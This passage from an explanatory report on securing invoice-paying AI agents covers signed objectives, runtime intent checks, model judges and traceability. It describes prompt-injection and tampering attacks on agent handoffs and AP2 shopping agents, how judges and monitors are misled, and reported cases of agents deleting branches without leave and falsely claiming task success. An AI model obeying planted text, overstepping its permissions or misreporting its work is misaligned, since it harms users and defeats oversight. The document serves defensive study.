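A company can sign version 1.0 without waiting for any of these designs. The canonical form, the hash and the signature all have published specifications, and an engineer can add the check to a payment system the company runs itself. Tying credentials to the record takes more cooperation. If the agent pays through a bank's own interface, the bank has to enforce the limit in the token.

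## What a signature on an objective protects, and what it leaves open

A valid signature shows that nobody has altered version 1.0 since the director signed it, but not that its limits were right or that the agent keeps to them. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters by passing the same requests between agents, with and without a signature, and attacking them at several points. Other researchers found a similar problem in AP2, where valid signatures can cover purchases the user never meant to make.

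### The experiment

Each of the 48 tasks is a short, invented business request about IT access, finance approvals or new suppliers. In one, the agents decide whether to grant an administrator account, hold a security review and open a supplier's network connection. Two sentences in each request state binding requirements, such as that the agents can't open the supplier's connection if they hold a security review. Other sentences state preferences, and the rest are background, including a rule from a withdrawn draft. The preferences conflict with one of the binding requirements, called the target. If the target is missing or weakened, the decision that best fits the preferences violates the original request.

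Only one agent, the orchestrator, reads the request. It writes a handoff for two workers and a merger. The workers propose values for different settings, and the merger combines their proposals into a final decision.

Chen and colleagues compared several forms of handoff. The simplest is a free-text summary. A structured handoff lists the requirements in words in separate fields, and the program carries out whatever the merger decides (in one variant, a model judge checks the decision first). In the third form, which they call a manifest, the orchestrator copies each binding sentence word for word and adds a predicate that code can test. Code discards any item whose quotation doesn't appear in the request, and later tests the merger's decision against the remaining predicates. If the decision fails, the merger gets one chance to correct it. If it still fails, the system abstains. A manifest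 is in effect a small objective record that a model writes afresh for each request. In the signed version, the system also abstains at once if the signature doesn't match.

Some runs had no attacker, or only a relay that shortened the handoff to 120 words. In others, an intermediary rewrote the target requirement on its way to the other agents, a worker received a tool result with a false claim that the requester had revised the requirement, or the merger received a note with a false claim that the requirement was only advisory. In a later series, the attacker added one line to the text that the orchestrator reads, so the corruption came before the signature.

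A violating decision is one that the system carries out even though it breaks a binding requirement. A completion is one that the system carries out and that satisfies every binding requirement. Both figures are needed because a system that always abstained would have no violations but would also complete nothing.

Most of the evidence comes from 1,440 runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Two other small models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, did 36 of the tasks under fewer attacks. The researchers registered their main hypotheses before the first run, but they added the other two models and the corrupted requests after seeing the results for Qwen3-8B.

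The table gives the share of runs that ended in a violating decision.

| Condition and model | Structured handoff | Unsigned record | Signed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker, Qwen3-8B | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| No attacker, gpt-oss-20b | 2.8% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| No attacker, gemma-4-12b | 8.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Tampering in transit, Qwen3-8B | 91.7% | 79.2% | 0% |
| Tampering in transit, gpt-oss-20b | 83.3% | 50.0% | 0% |
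| Tampering in transit, gemma-4-12b | 100% | 91.7% | 0% |
| Corrupted request, Qwen3-8B | 79.2% | 41.7% | 37.5% |
| Corrupted request, gpt-oss-20b | 72.2% | 80.6% | 63.9% |
| Corrupted request, gemma-4-12b | 97.2% | 100% | 97.2% |

### What the signature stopped

Across the three attacks that came after signing, Qwen3-8B made violating decisions in 69.4% of runs with structured handoffs and 9.0% with signed records. The signature accounts for only part of this reduction. Two of the attacks, a false tool result and a false note, don't change the record, and unsigned records did exactly as well as signed ones against them. For those two attacks, the improvement came from the code that tested the decision.

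When the intermediary rewrote the requirement, unsigned records led to violating decisions 79.2% of the time, and signed records never did. The violations got through because the code tested each decision against the attacker's version. The zero for signed records follows from how signatures work. The 79.2% is more informative, because it shows that an automatic check offers little protection if an attacker can edit the requirement it checks against.

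With signed records, the system abstained in 97.9% of the tampered runs and completed none of them. An attacker who can alter the record can therefore stop the invoice agent from paying anyone. For payments, this is usually the better way to fail, since the finance manager can still pay urgent bills by hand, but a failed signature check should alert somebody quickly. A company could also have the system try to fetch a clean copy of the record, which the experimental system didn't do.

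Harmless rewriting also invalidates a signed record. Only 2.1% of signed records were rejected on receipt after passing through the relay that shortened handoffs, but that relay had been instructed to keep the format. A program that compacts an agent's history would have to copy the signed record unchanged instead of summarizing it, much as pinning does.

### What the records cost without an attacker

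Without an attacker, signed records reduced Qwen3-8B's violating decisions from 56.2% to 14.6%, but completions stayed at 43.8%. The system caught many of the bad decisions and abstained in 39.6% of runs, but the agents didn't make better decisions.

The other two models rarely broke a requirement with a structured handoff, so they had little room to improve. Both did slightly worse with signed records, but the difference for each is only three runs out of 36 and could be chance. Chen and colleagues attribute gpt-oss-20b's decline to code that enforced wrongly extracted items. Completions fell by more, from 97.2% to 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b and from 91.7% to 77.8% for gemma-4-12b. In eight of its 36 tasks, gpt-oss-20b produced no usable record, and three of those failures came from a formatting quirk that an engineer could probably fix.

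For a model that already follows instructions well, the reason to sign an objective is therefore the risk of tampering. A 12-task trial with GPT-5.6-luna, OpenAI's low-cost model, is consistent with this. The model made no violating decisions with intact structured handoffs, but it made violating decisions in seven of 12 runs after someone tampered with the handoffs. The researchers didn't test any flagship model, and their requests were synthetic, with three settings and two binding requirements each. A stronger model would probably extract requirements better, but it would be no better protected against tampering if it received only the altered text and had nothing to compare it with.

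### Records that were wrong when signed

Qwen3-8B made many extraction errors even without an attacker. Its records captured 85.1% of the binding requirements with exactly the right meaning, and 70.4% of the items in them were correct. The target requirement was right in 80.9% of records. The most common error was treating a preference as binding, which happened with 54 of the 139 items that passed the code's checks. The word-for-word quotation rule couldn't catch this because the preferences were in the request. A similar error in the invoice agent's record would turn R6, which only covers whom to pay first, into a ban on paying anyone else.

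To isolate the effect of these errors, Chen and colleagues also gave Qwen3-8B records they had built from the correct requirements. Violating decisions fell to zero under every attack, which was almost guaranteed because the code now tested exactly what the researchers scored. Completions without an attacker rose from 43.8% to 60.4%, so extraction errors had also been preventing some useful work. The system still abstained in the other 39.6% of runs because Qwen3-8B often failed to find a permitted decision even with a correct record.

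An attacker can cause such errors deliberately. In the corrupted requests, the attacker added a line, either claiming that the requester had withdrawn or changed the target requirement or telling the orchestrator to omit it. With signed records, violating decisions rose from 14.6% to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7% to 97.2% for gemma-4-12b. In all of those violating runs, the record was already wrong when the program signed it, and the signatures were all valid. The quotation rule didn't help either, because the attacker's line was part of the text the orchestrator received.

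Signed records did somewhat better than unsigned ones with gpt-oss-20b, but the signature can't be the reason, because the orchestrator had written identical records in both cases. The researchers attributed the difference to variation in how the later agents used them.

They conclude that extraction is the trust boundary, the point where a system has to stop assuming that text is safe. A company's exposure depends on who does the extracting. People wrote version 1.0, and the finance director read it before approving it for a quarter. The company would have the experiment's weakness if the manager instead forwarded an email thread each month, a model turned the thread into a record, and a service signed the record automatically. A supplier's comment further down the thread could then become part of the objective.

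### Checks before signing

Chen and colleagues propose eight checks and procedures for the step between extraction and signing. Each item must quote the request, and the quoted text must be the user's own, not forwarded material. A binding item must contain a word such as "must" or "never". Every binding sentence in the request must have an item, and an exception must refer to the rule it modifies. If any check fails, the program must refuse to sign. A person must confirm items with irreversible or external effects, and the signed record must include a hash of the request and the results of the checks, so that an auditor can repeat the checks.

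They wrote code for six of the eight, leaving out the person and the audit data, and applied it to the signed-record runs they had already recorded. The code blocked all 76 violating decisions that had followed a corrupted request. The completeness check caught all of them because the user's original sentence was still in the request and no valid item covered it. Labels separating the user's own text from forwarded text did not change the outcome.

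The checks also refused 45.8% of the requests that involved no attacker for Qwen3-8B, 11.1% for gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% for gemma-4-12b. Many of these refusals did no harm. Of the 22 for Qwen3-8B, seven prevented a violating decision, 11 stopped runs that would have failed anyway, and four blocked a correct decision. Of the 12 for the other two models, only one blocked a correct decision. The completion rate fell by 8.3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 2.8 for gpt-oss-20b and none for gemma-4-12b. In a company, somebody would still have to look into each refusal, justified or not.

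The researchers acknowledge that these results are a best case. They took some of the words the code looks for from their own attacks, and the attacker never adapted to the checks. A differently worded line might get past the checks, and so might a predicate that misstates a sentence it quotes correctly.

The invoice agent's company relies mainly on human confirmation, which is among the parts that weren't tested. A director can compare seven rules with a one-sentence request in a few minutes, but it would be harder to confirm a new record carefully for every request.

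### Valid signatures on unintended purchases

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that prompt injection (planting text that redirects a model) can't feasibly be prevented, and treats every model and agent as a potential attacker. The protocol relies on signed conditions, such as a maximum amount, to limit the damage.

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (January 2026) showed that planted text could affect what an AP2 shopping agent recommended. They asked an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash for outdoor basketball shoes. When a product description contained a hidden instruction, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and the mandates remained cryptographically valid. Ten trials of one task with one model show that the attack is possible but give little indication of how often it would work elsewhere.

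*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a broader analysis, lists 48 threats to version 0.2 of the protocol and rates eight as high risk. In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. A sub-agent compares the proposed mandate with the request, but a recent release has changed its prompt so that it accepts a higher amount if the context seems to justify one. The merchant then claims in its terms that the purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom". The sub-agent raises no warning, the user accepts this explanation and approves the mandate, and the merchant charges $80, with every signature valid.

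In their remedy, the agent rejects any prompt that doesn't belong to an approved release, as with the release manifest described earlier. Code outside the model enforces the user's limit, and the approval screen shows the exact maximum. The invoice agent's baseline should therefore include its own prompt and the prompt of any model that drafts or checks the record, since an edit to that model's prompt can change the objective before anyone signs it. Because no complete AP2 deployment was public, Aviv and colleagues attacked a system they built themselves, so they can't say how common such weaknesses are in practice.

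Stricter checks after signing wouldn't help in this case. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) added checks that let each mandate be used only once and only in its intended context. The checks stopped every simulated attempt to reuse or redirect a mandate, and took about 3.8 milliseconds each. But the $80 camera purchase would pass them, because the merchant uses the mandate once, for the purchase it describes.

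### What A-VIP blocks, and where it asks the user

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) attacked AP2's sample shopping agent, running on Google's inexpensive Flash-Lite models. Instructions in a product description led the agent to look up another user's payment methods in 90% of 50 scenarios and to corrupt the shopping cart in 56% of 50. These rates are for the most effective of three rounds of wording. The first round succeeded in 32% and 14% of scenarios, respectively.

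Their third attack puts only a false claim in the description, with no instruction. For example, it might claim that the cheaper product has been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one. The agent then recommended the more expensive product in 73.3% of 90 scenarios. Each of the 17 Google models tested was misled by such claims at least 23.3% of the time. Claude Opus 5 was misled 1.2% of the time and sometimes checked availability with the merchant instead. A better model can evidently resist most of these claims, but a protocol's owner can't decide which model each company uses.

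The sample agent also left the mandate's conditions empty, and AP2's software finds no violations in an empty list. Filling them in would have helped. Louck and colleagues applied two conditions to carts from a related set of attacks. A list of allowed payees rejected all 634 redirected payments, and a price limit set at the requested amount rejected all 534 inflated prices. Neither condition caught an extra item that left the total unchanged.

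Their defence, A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection), adds checks that don't depend on reading the merchant's text. It prevents lookups of other people's accounts by giving the agent a single-use token, tied to the logged-in session, the cart and the merchant, instead of letting it name an account. To protect the cart, the shopping software stores each product and price as it displays them. Code then rejects a cart with an item that the user wasn't shown, a changed price, too large a quantity, the wrong payee or a total that doesn't add up. In the tests, these checks blocked both kinds of instruction attack and didn't reject any legitimate purchases. They assume that the software that stores the listing can be trusted.

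The false claims are harder to deal with. All 68 carts from successful attacks of this kind correctly passed the checks, because each contained a displayed product at its displayed price. A-VIP therefore compares the chosen product's price with that of the cheapest product that meets the request. If the chosen product costs more and the user hasn't set a budget, A-VIP asks the user to confirm. It asked for confirmation on all 68 carts. It also did so for all 16 legitimate requests where a more expensive product was the right choice and the user had set no budget, but for none of the eight where the user had set one.

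A question helps only if the user reads it, and none appears if the promoted product is also the cheapest match. Louck and colleagues write that a stated budget removes the unnecessary questions without reducing coverage. But under the rule they describe, a manipulated purchase within the budget would also go through without a question. The budget would limit the loss, though the user wouldn't learn of the manipulation.

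The invoice agent has a similar weakness in R6, which requires it to pay first the suppliers whom a delay would hurt most. A supplier could write on its invoices that late payment would force it to lay off staff. If the agent paid that supplier first because of this claim, it would break no rule, every amount would be correct, and the signature on the record would be valid. The company could follow A-VIP and have the agent ask the finance manager whenever the weekly limit forces a choice. That happened in three of the 12 weeks in the test of version 1.1, so the manager would answer about one question a month.

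## Checking each action against the objective while the agent runs

The company could plan that monthly question because it knew where R6 was weak. The rest of the agent's work needs runtime intent validation, which compares each proposed action with the approved objective before the action takes effect. Methods range from a short list of rules to a second language model that assesses each action. They differ in what they detect, how much legitimate work they stop and how often they interrupt somebody.

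### Checking the action itself

A check protects little if the agent can run something other than what the check approved. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a system in which a planner drafts an action, a gate with fixed rules allows it, refuses it or asks a person, and an executor carries it out. In an early version, the gate approved a structured description of the action, and only that description had to stay the same after approval. An agent could get approval, replace the file the description referred to, and run the replacement. When Jing tried seven such swaps end to end, two deleted a decoy file.

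The repaired version records a hash of the file it approves and recomputes the hash just before running the file. Adding this check to the executor raised the share of blocked alterations from 61.3% to 90.3%. Approvals also have to be single-use. The system blocked 77.8% of attempts to reuse an old approval before Jing added this restriction, and all of them afterward.

If the finance manager approves "pay the paper supplier's March bill" and the invoice agent can still change the account number, the money can go to the wrong account despite the approval. The payment system should hash the payee, account, amount, currency and invoice number together, accept the approval only for that hash, and cancel the approval after one use.

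Jing's full system cut the success rate of 117 disguised commands from 98.3% to 7.7%, but it also refused 11.1% of 54 legitimate tasks. Without the system's operating-system sandbox, which limits where a program can write files, 30.8% of the attacks succeeded. The nearest equivalent for the invoice agent would be a bank account that never holds more than a week's budget, which would cap the loss from anything the checks miss.

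Jing also tried a simpler alternative, telling a model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra let through between 89.8% and 100% of the disguised commands. These figures overstate how willing the models were to act, because they count a request for approval as permission, since an agent working alone might grant its own request. The models were also inconsistent, which this scoring rule does less to explain. All five repetitions of a case gave the same answer only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model.

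### Fixed rules for a declared purpose

Omnigent, open-source software from Databricks, attaches a purpose to each session. *Permission isn't purpose*, by Sinha and Zaharia, demonstrates this with an agent that checks the quality of a customer table and posts a summary to a dashboard. The agent also has a tool for granting people access to tables, because other jobs need it. An attacker writes a note into a field of the table, claiming that an outside auditor needs access. If the session has no declared purpose, the agent grants the access and logs it as routine audit work.

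To declare a purpose, someone describes the job in plain language, the agent drafts rules from the description, and a person approves them. Before each tool call runs, the software checks it against those rules. Here the rules allow reading the table, require a person's consent to post to the dashboard, and forbid granting access, so the attack fails and the quality check still finishes. The agent can't edit or remove a rule, and a denial always overrides a permission.

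Sinha and Zaharia report only this demonstration and give no error rates. Like narrower permissions, their method helps little when the job needs the dangerous tool, as paying invoices does. They also acknowledge that the rules control which actions run but not the content those actions carry. False text from the table could still reach the dashboard if the person approving the post overlooked it.

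A rule that checks one action at a time also misses harmful combinations. In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, Errico (2026) gives the example of an agent that may read customer records and may send email, but shouldn't email those records to outsiders. Under Errico's specification, the checking program keeps a history of the session. It always blocks forbidden actions. It also uses the history to block normally permitted actions that conflict with the user's request, and it can permit normally denied actions that the user plainly asked for. If the history isn't enough to decide, the program suspends the action until it has more information. Code can check R3, the weekly limit, by computing a sum from the history, but few other combinations can be checked that way.

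### A graph of expected steps

A more detailed check compares each action with the steps the task should take. In *SIEVE*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a model draw a graph of these steps from the user's request before the agent starts work. Each node is an expected tool call, and the arrows show which calls must come first. The graph also shows where each argument should come from: a fixed value in the request, a named field in an earlier tool's result, or an entire earlier result when the exact part isn't known beforehand.

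For the invoice agent, the graph might require the account number to come from the bank-details field of the supplier database. Code compares the proposed payment with that field. If the call is the expected one and every argument matches, the payment goes ahead without another model call. If something conflicts, or the code can't work out the expected value, SIEVE computes a score:

score = 0.1 × relevance + 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × source + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

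Relevance measures how similar the agent's stated reason is to the user's request. Necessity is a model's rating of whether the task needs the action. Source measures how reliable the information behind the action is. Risk is a fixed number for each tool, from 0.1 for reading a file to 1.0 for transferring money. SIEVE approves an action that scores at least 0.8, blocks one that scores 0.5 or less, and asks the user about anything in between.

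Suppose an action scores 0.8 for relevance, 0.9 for necessity and 0.5 for source. If the action reads a file, the total is 0.85 and SIEVE approves it. If it transfers money, the total is 0.76 and SIEVE requests confirmation. The model's rating contributes most to the total in both cases. When Liang and colleagues removed that rating in one test, the attack success rate rose from 0.5% to 5.0%, and the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 82.5% to 66.5%.

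SIEVE was compared with three other defences on AgentLure, a benchmark in which the right action depends on what the agent reads during the task. IPIGuard holds the agent to a plan made in advance, while DRIFT and ARGUS call models more often than SIEVE does. The agent ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro and faced 320 attacks.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
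|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 100% | 47.5% |
| IPIGuard | 2.8% | 42.5% | 27.2% |
| DRIFT | 6.6% | 82.5% | 40.9% |
| ARGUS | 9.7% | 90.0% | 39.1% |
| SIEVE | 5.9% | 97.5% | 43.8% |

IPIGuard stopped the most attacks but also blocked more than half of the legitimate work, which shows that a rigid plan works badly for tasks that change as the agent learns more. On AgentDojo, where the user usually specifies the action outright, SIEVE reduced attack success from 12.0% to 0.3%. It completed 87.6% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 89.7% for an undefended agent. Task completion dropped more on AgentLure with GPT-5.4 mini, from 31.9% to 20.6% under attack. In all these tests, a simulated user who knew only the original request answered the questions, so the results don't show how real users would cope with them.

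Checking actions with code before using a model saves money without reducing accuracy. A version that sent every monitored action to the model completed the same share of tasks but needed 3.60 model checks per task instead of 2.05. Checks can also be fast. In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), checking a call's arguments took a median of 64 milliseconds, not counting the model call that first extracts the user's intent.

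That extraction can go wrong, as it did with the signed records, and nobody approves SIEVE's graph before the agent starts. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a system where a model writes a certificate of what each request permits. In 198 trials with hostile or ambiguous requests, the system accepted 40 unsafe drafts, mostly because the certificate or the proposed call left out the limit on the amount or resource. None of the 40 had an unsafe effect.

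In all 19 successful attacks on SIEVE in the main AgentLure test, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in an outside document, and the attacker had replaced those instructions completely. In one case, the user told the agent to carry out the action item in a calendar event, and the altered event told it to share a budget file with an outsider. The agent could see nothing that distinguished the altered event from a real one. The invoice agent has the same problem whenever it takes a payee and an amount from an invoice. Checking the invoice against purchase orders and delivery notes helps because the sender of the invoice doesn't control them.

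### Similarity to the original request

*Structural Enforcement of Goal Integrity in AI Agents via Separation-of-Powers Architecture* (Xiang, 2026) uses a simpler measure of whether an agent has left its task. A model turns the request into a typed intent, such as a payment, and a separate small model scores how similar the intent's type is to the request's wording. The program rejects the action if the score falls below a threshold. The comparison takes 8 to 15 milliseconds.

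Xiang tested it on 5,000 tasks designed to make the agent pursue a different goal under similar wording, such as leaking data while appearing to summarise it. Attack success fell from 41.2% to 3.9%. The check missed 6.3% of the divergent intents and rejected 4.8% of legitimate ones. The tests used a threshold of 0.82, whereas the design's default is 0.40, so the results are weak evidence of how the default would perform. The full system also included several other checks. Removing the similarity check raised attack success to 21.3%, while removing the fixed authorisation rules raised it to 34.8%.

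Most of the attacks that got through shared many words with the request, and Xiang accepts that a stricter threshold would reject more legitimate multi-step work. The measure is too coarse for payments because it compares the type of action with the request, so a payment of €500 gets the same score as one of €50,000. A useful step can also look unrelated to the request, since "find the delivery note" has little in common with "pay this month's approved invoices".

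### Model judges

A model judge reads the objective and the proposed action, sometimes with the history, and decides whether the action fits the objective. It is the only one of these methods that can apply a word such as "genuine" without someone first turning it into a rule. The question is how much accuracy a company loses by using a judge for checks that code could do.

Chen and colleagues compared code with a judge on the same decisions in their signed-record experiment. Whenever code tested the agents' first decision, the judge also gave a verdict, which had no effect. In runs where an attacker had planted a false tool result or note, code flagged 78.7% of 61 decisions that broke the user's requirements, and the judge flagged 59.0%. Code missed the rest largely because the record was wrong. In runs without an attacker, the judge wrongly flagged 12 more of 28 correct decisions than code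 did.

These results come from the small model Qwen3-8B. Agents running on the other two models made only 4 and 11 violating decisions, too few for a useful comparison, and neither judge had more false alarms than the code. The tasks also favoured code, because the researchers built every requirement from a few settings with numeric values. The experiment supports using code for R2, R3 and R4, but it doesn't show that a judge is a poor choice for R5.

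A judge also can't correct for a false description of what it is judging. When Chen and colleagues let the judge decide after an attacker had altered the requirements in transit, agents on gpt-oss-20b made violating decisions in 83.3% of runs, the same rate as without a judge. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, found that a file name could be enough to mislead a judge. Their agent signs documents, and the judge receives the user's request and facts about the proposed signature, such as the file's name and size. When the user asked for "contract.txt", the judge blocked every attempt to substitute "appendix_b.txt" but approved all 60 attempts to substitute "contract_v2_final_approved.txt".

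A hash of the approved document stops both substitutions, but only if someone knows the document in advance. If the user asks the agent to sign whatever needs signing, there is nothing to hash. In that case the judge approved all 264 signing requests, and the attacks failed only because a rule sent such requests to a person. The finance manager can't hash next week's invoices either, but the company can hash each purchase order when it places the order.

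A model judges an agent's actions better when asked a more specific question. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026), asking a model to link an action to explicit evidence in the context detected errors substantially better than asking it directly whether the action was acceptable. An example of such an error is an agent sending Daniel $30 when the user wanted to request $30 from him.

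Companies have begun to rely on judges. Anthropic built one into its coding tool Claude Code as "auto mode", after its models had deleted remote branches because of a misread instruction and attempted changes to a production database. According to gu-log's (2026) summary of Anthropic's evaluation, the first stage wrongly stopped 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which the model had overstepped. The full system wrongly stopped only 0.4% but missed 17%. The 17% is a rough figure because there were so few cases, but the change shows that Anthropic accepted more missed cases in order to interrupt developers less.

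This is close to intent anchoring, which Wang and colleagues found in none of the 21 systems they surveyed in April. They object that an attacker who can mislead the agent with planted text can try to mislead the judge the same way. Restricting what the judge reads makes this harder, but the file-name attack shows that even a short field can carry a false claim.

### What an agent's declared reason can prove

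Another approach requires the agent to explain each action before taking it. In *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, Sato (2026) proposes a form that the agent submits with each action. The form lists the action, the goal it serves, the kind of reasoning behind it, the agent's confidence from 0 to 1 and whether a person should decide. A separate program signs and logs the form before applying any rules, so the agent can't invent a reason afterwards.

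In Sato's example, an agent tries to process a payment and a rule denies it. The agent submits a second form that says the amount exceeds what it may pay alone and asks for a person's approval, which pauses the session. After a person approves, the agent submits a third form citing the approval, and the payment goes through. The program then compares the declared action with the executed one and stops the session if they differ by even one character.

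The log proves that the agent submitted this statement before acting and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the stated reason is true or caused the action. Sato says so and treats the confidence figure as unverified. The automatic comparison checks only the name of the action, such as "ProcessPayment", not the payee or the amount, and it happens after the payment.

One of Sato's sample rules permits a payment when the agent declares that it is following an instruction. Unless the program also looks up the instruction, an agent could satisfy that rule by choosing the right word from a list. Agents sometimes make false statements about their work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents doing tasks in simulated personal apps. When agents designed to announce that they had finished failed a task, they claimed success in 75.8% of cases, contradicting the apps'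 database. Such claims can also mislead judges that read them, because the judges look for the same signs of completion.

A declaration is most useful when it includes details that can be checked, which "This payment is appropriate" does not. If the agent instead declares "This pays invoice 2291 under purchase order 7750", code can look up both numbers and reject the payment if they don't match, and a reviewer can later compare the declaration with the log.

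### Three payments

On Tuesday 2 March 2027, version 1.1 of the invoice record is in force, with a limit of €8,000 per invoice. The agent has paid €11,000 so far this week. It proposes to pay a paper supplier and a cleaning firm. On Thursday it proposes to pay the paper supplier again, because the supplier has re-sent the same bill under a new number and a clerk has approved it without noticing the duplicate.

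| Rule | Paper supplier, €6,200 | Cleaning firm, €3,100 | Paper supplier again, €6,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, due within 7 days | Due 5 March | Due 4 March | Due 5 March |
| R2, at most €8,000 | Met | Met | Met |
| R3, week's total if paid | €17,200 | €20,300 | €23,400 |
| R4, bank details | Unchanged since 2024 | Changed on 18 February | Unchanged since 2024 |
| R5, goods ordered and received | Yes | Yes | Yes |
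| Result | Pay | Do not pay | Pay, wrongly |

Code settles everything about the first payment except R5, and the order and delivery note leave little doubt about R5. R4 bars the second payment, and no judge should be able to override that rule, because a fraudster would also send a convincing explanation for a change of bank details. The manager can phone the cleaning firm and, if it really has changed banks, pay it by hand.

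Most of the checks fail to catch the duplicate payment. The purpose-based rules permit the payment tool, and the account and amount are in the right fields for a graph that specifies one payment per approved invoice. The duplicate has the same similarity score as the first payment. The agent can truthfully declare that it is paying an approved invoice due on Friday. A judge given only the record and the proposed payment has no basis for rejecting it.

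A judge that also has the records of the week's earlier payments could detect that the supplier and amount are the same. The information it receives probably matters more here than how capable it is. If it finds a match, it should refer the payment to the manager, because two separate deliveries can cost the same. Once the manager has found the duplicate, the company can add a rule that allows one payment per delivery note, so that code can catch this kind of duplicate without a judge.

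### False alarms and the people who answer them

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 depart from the objective. The check detects 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It then raises 8 true alerts and about 100 false ones, and it misses 2 departures. The share of alerts that are real is

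p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the share of actions that depart from the objective, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Here it is 7.4%, or about one alert in 14.

The next table applies the same assumption of 10 departures to some of the measured error rates. The rates come from different tests, so the table doesn't rank the methods.

| Check | Detected | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share real |
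|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 80% | 1% | 8 | 100 | 7.4% |
| Auto mode, first stage, from gu-log | 93.4% | 8.5% | 9 | 849 | 1.1% |
| Auto mode, full system, from gu-log | 83% | 0.4% | 8 | 40 | 17% |
| Similarity threshold, from Xiang | 93.7% | 4.8% | 9 | 480 | 1.9% |

Departures may be more common than this. *AgentTracer* (2026) compared 394 steps in agents' logs with the users' intent, in sessions without any attack, and flagged 38 of them. On review, 25 were real deviations and 13 were false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 3.5% among the legitimate steps. Two-thirds of the alerts were right because deviations were common enough, at least 6% of the steps. A company should estimate how often its own agents deviate, from a sample of their logs, before it decides how much checking is practical.

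A person would need nine hours to review the 108 alerts in the example, at five minutes each. If the invoice agent makes 20 tool calls per payment, 10,000 actions cover about 500 payments, or 14 weeks of work at the rate in the test of version 1.1. The finance manager would get about eight alerts a week and need 40 minutes to review them, which is much less than the roughly six hours a week the agent saves. But the manager would have to stay alert through a long run of false alarms.

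People often miss dangerous actions when they review an agent's requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a test in which one permission request in each session was replaced by a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Early in a session people blocked about 17%, but after 50 or more requests they blocked about 5%. If the finance manager did no better than the average tester, about one of the eight true alerts would lead to a refusal, and nine of the ten departures would go ahead.

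That estimate is probably too pessimistic. The testers were answering routine requests, whereas an alert can show the manager that something looks wrong and why. "Same supplier and amount as Tuesday's payment" is easier to act on than a bare request to approve €6,200. Anthropic also sells the product that did well in the comparison.

The company can cut false alerts from 100 to about five in 14 weeks by having the judge review only the 500 payments, assuming the same 1% false-alarm rate. Fixed rules then have to cover the agent's other tools, such as any that can edit a supplier's bank details. The company also has to decide what happens when nobody answers an alert. Jing's system treats no answer as a refusal, which is safer for payments but leaves suppliers unpaid while the manager is on holiday, so the record should name a deputy.

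## Tracing actions back to the objective: what requirements traceability offers

The payment system's checks determine whether a payment goes ahead. When the finance director reviews the agent's work weeks later, the director has other questions, such as why the agent emailed a supplier or whether it would ask for help when data is missing. Engineers answer such questions with requirements traceability, which means recording links between each requirement and the work done to meet it.

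### Links before and after the record

*An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (Gotel and Finkelstein, 1994) defines traceability as "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement", both forwards and backwards. It divides that life in two when the requirement enters an approved specification. Earlier links lead back to the people and statements behind the requirement, and later ones lead forward to the design, code and tests. According to Jarke (1998), the later links help engineers verify compliance and judge what a change will affect, while the earlier ones document the reasons and politics behind a requirement.

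Gotel and Finkelstein's research, which involved more than 100 practitioners, found that most of the problems people blamed on poor traceability came from missing links between requirements and what came before the specification. The most common complaint was that people couldn't find or reach the sources of a requirement.

The invoice agent's record has this weakness too. It includes the finance manager's original sentence, which explains R1, and the change request for version 1.1, which connects R2 to the policy on two signatures. But it doesn't show who chose the 30-day period in R4, the ban on paying suppliers with new bank details. If the manager asks to shorten the period to 14 days, the director won't know who to ask about it or what risk the 30 days were meant to cover.

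Standards for safety-critical software require links in both directions. DO-178C, which covers software in civil aircraft, has developers trace requirements down to code and tests, and code and tests back up to requirements. An engineer can find requirements that nobody implemented by tracing down, and code that no requirement calls for, which might do something unexpected in flight, by tracing up.

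### A trace matrix for one day's work

A trace matrix is a table of these links. On Tuesday 2 March, when the invoice agent deals with the paper supplier's bill for €6,200 and the cleaning firm's bill for €3,100, suppose it makes eight tool calls:

1. List the approved invoices due by 9 March.
2. Add up this week's payments so far.
3. Look up the paper supplier's bank details.
4. Look up the cleaning firm's bank details.
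5. Fetch the order and delivery note for the paper.
6. Pay the paper supplier €6,200.
7. Email the cleaning firm to ask it to confirm its new account.
8. Send the finance manager a summary of the day.

A call serves a rule if it carries out the rule, collects data for it, or makes a payment that the company's systems check against the rule.

| Rule in version 1.1 | Subgoal | Tool calls | Test before release |
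|---|---|---|---|
| R1, pay invoices due within 7 days | Pay what is due | 1, 6 | Run on past invoices |
| R2, at most €8,000 per invoice | Stay within the limits | 6 | Run on past invoices |
| R3, at most €40,000 a week | Stay within the limits | 2, 6 | Run on past invoices |
| R4, no supplier with new bank details | Avoid fraud | 3, 4, 6 | Run on past invoices |
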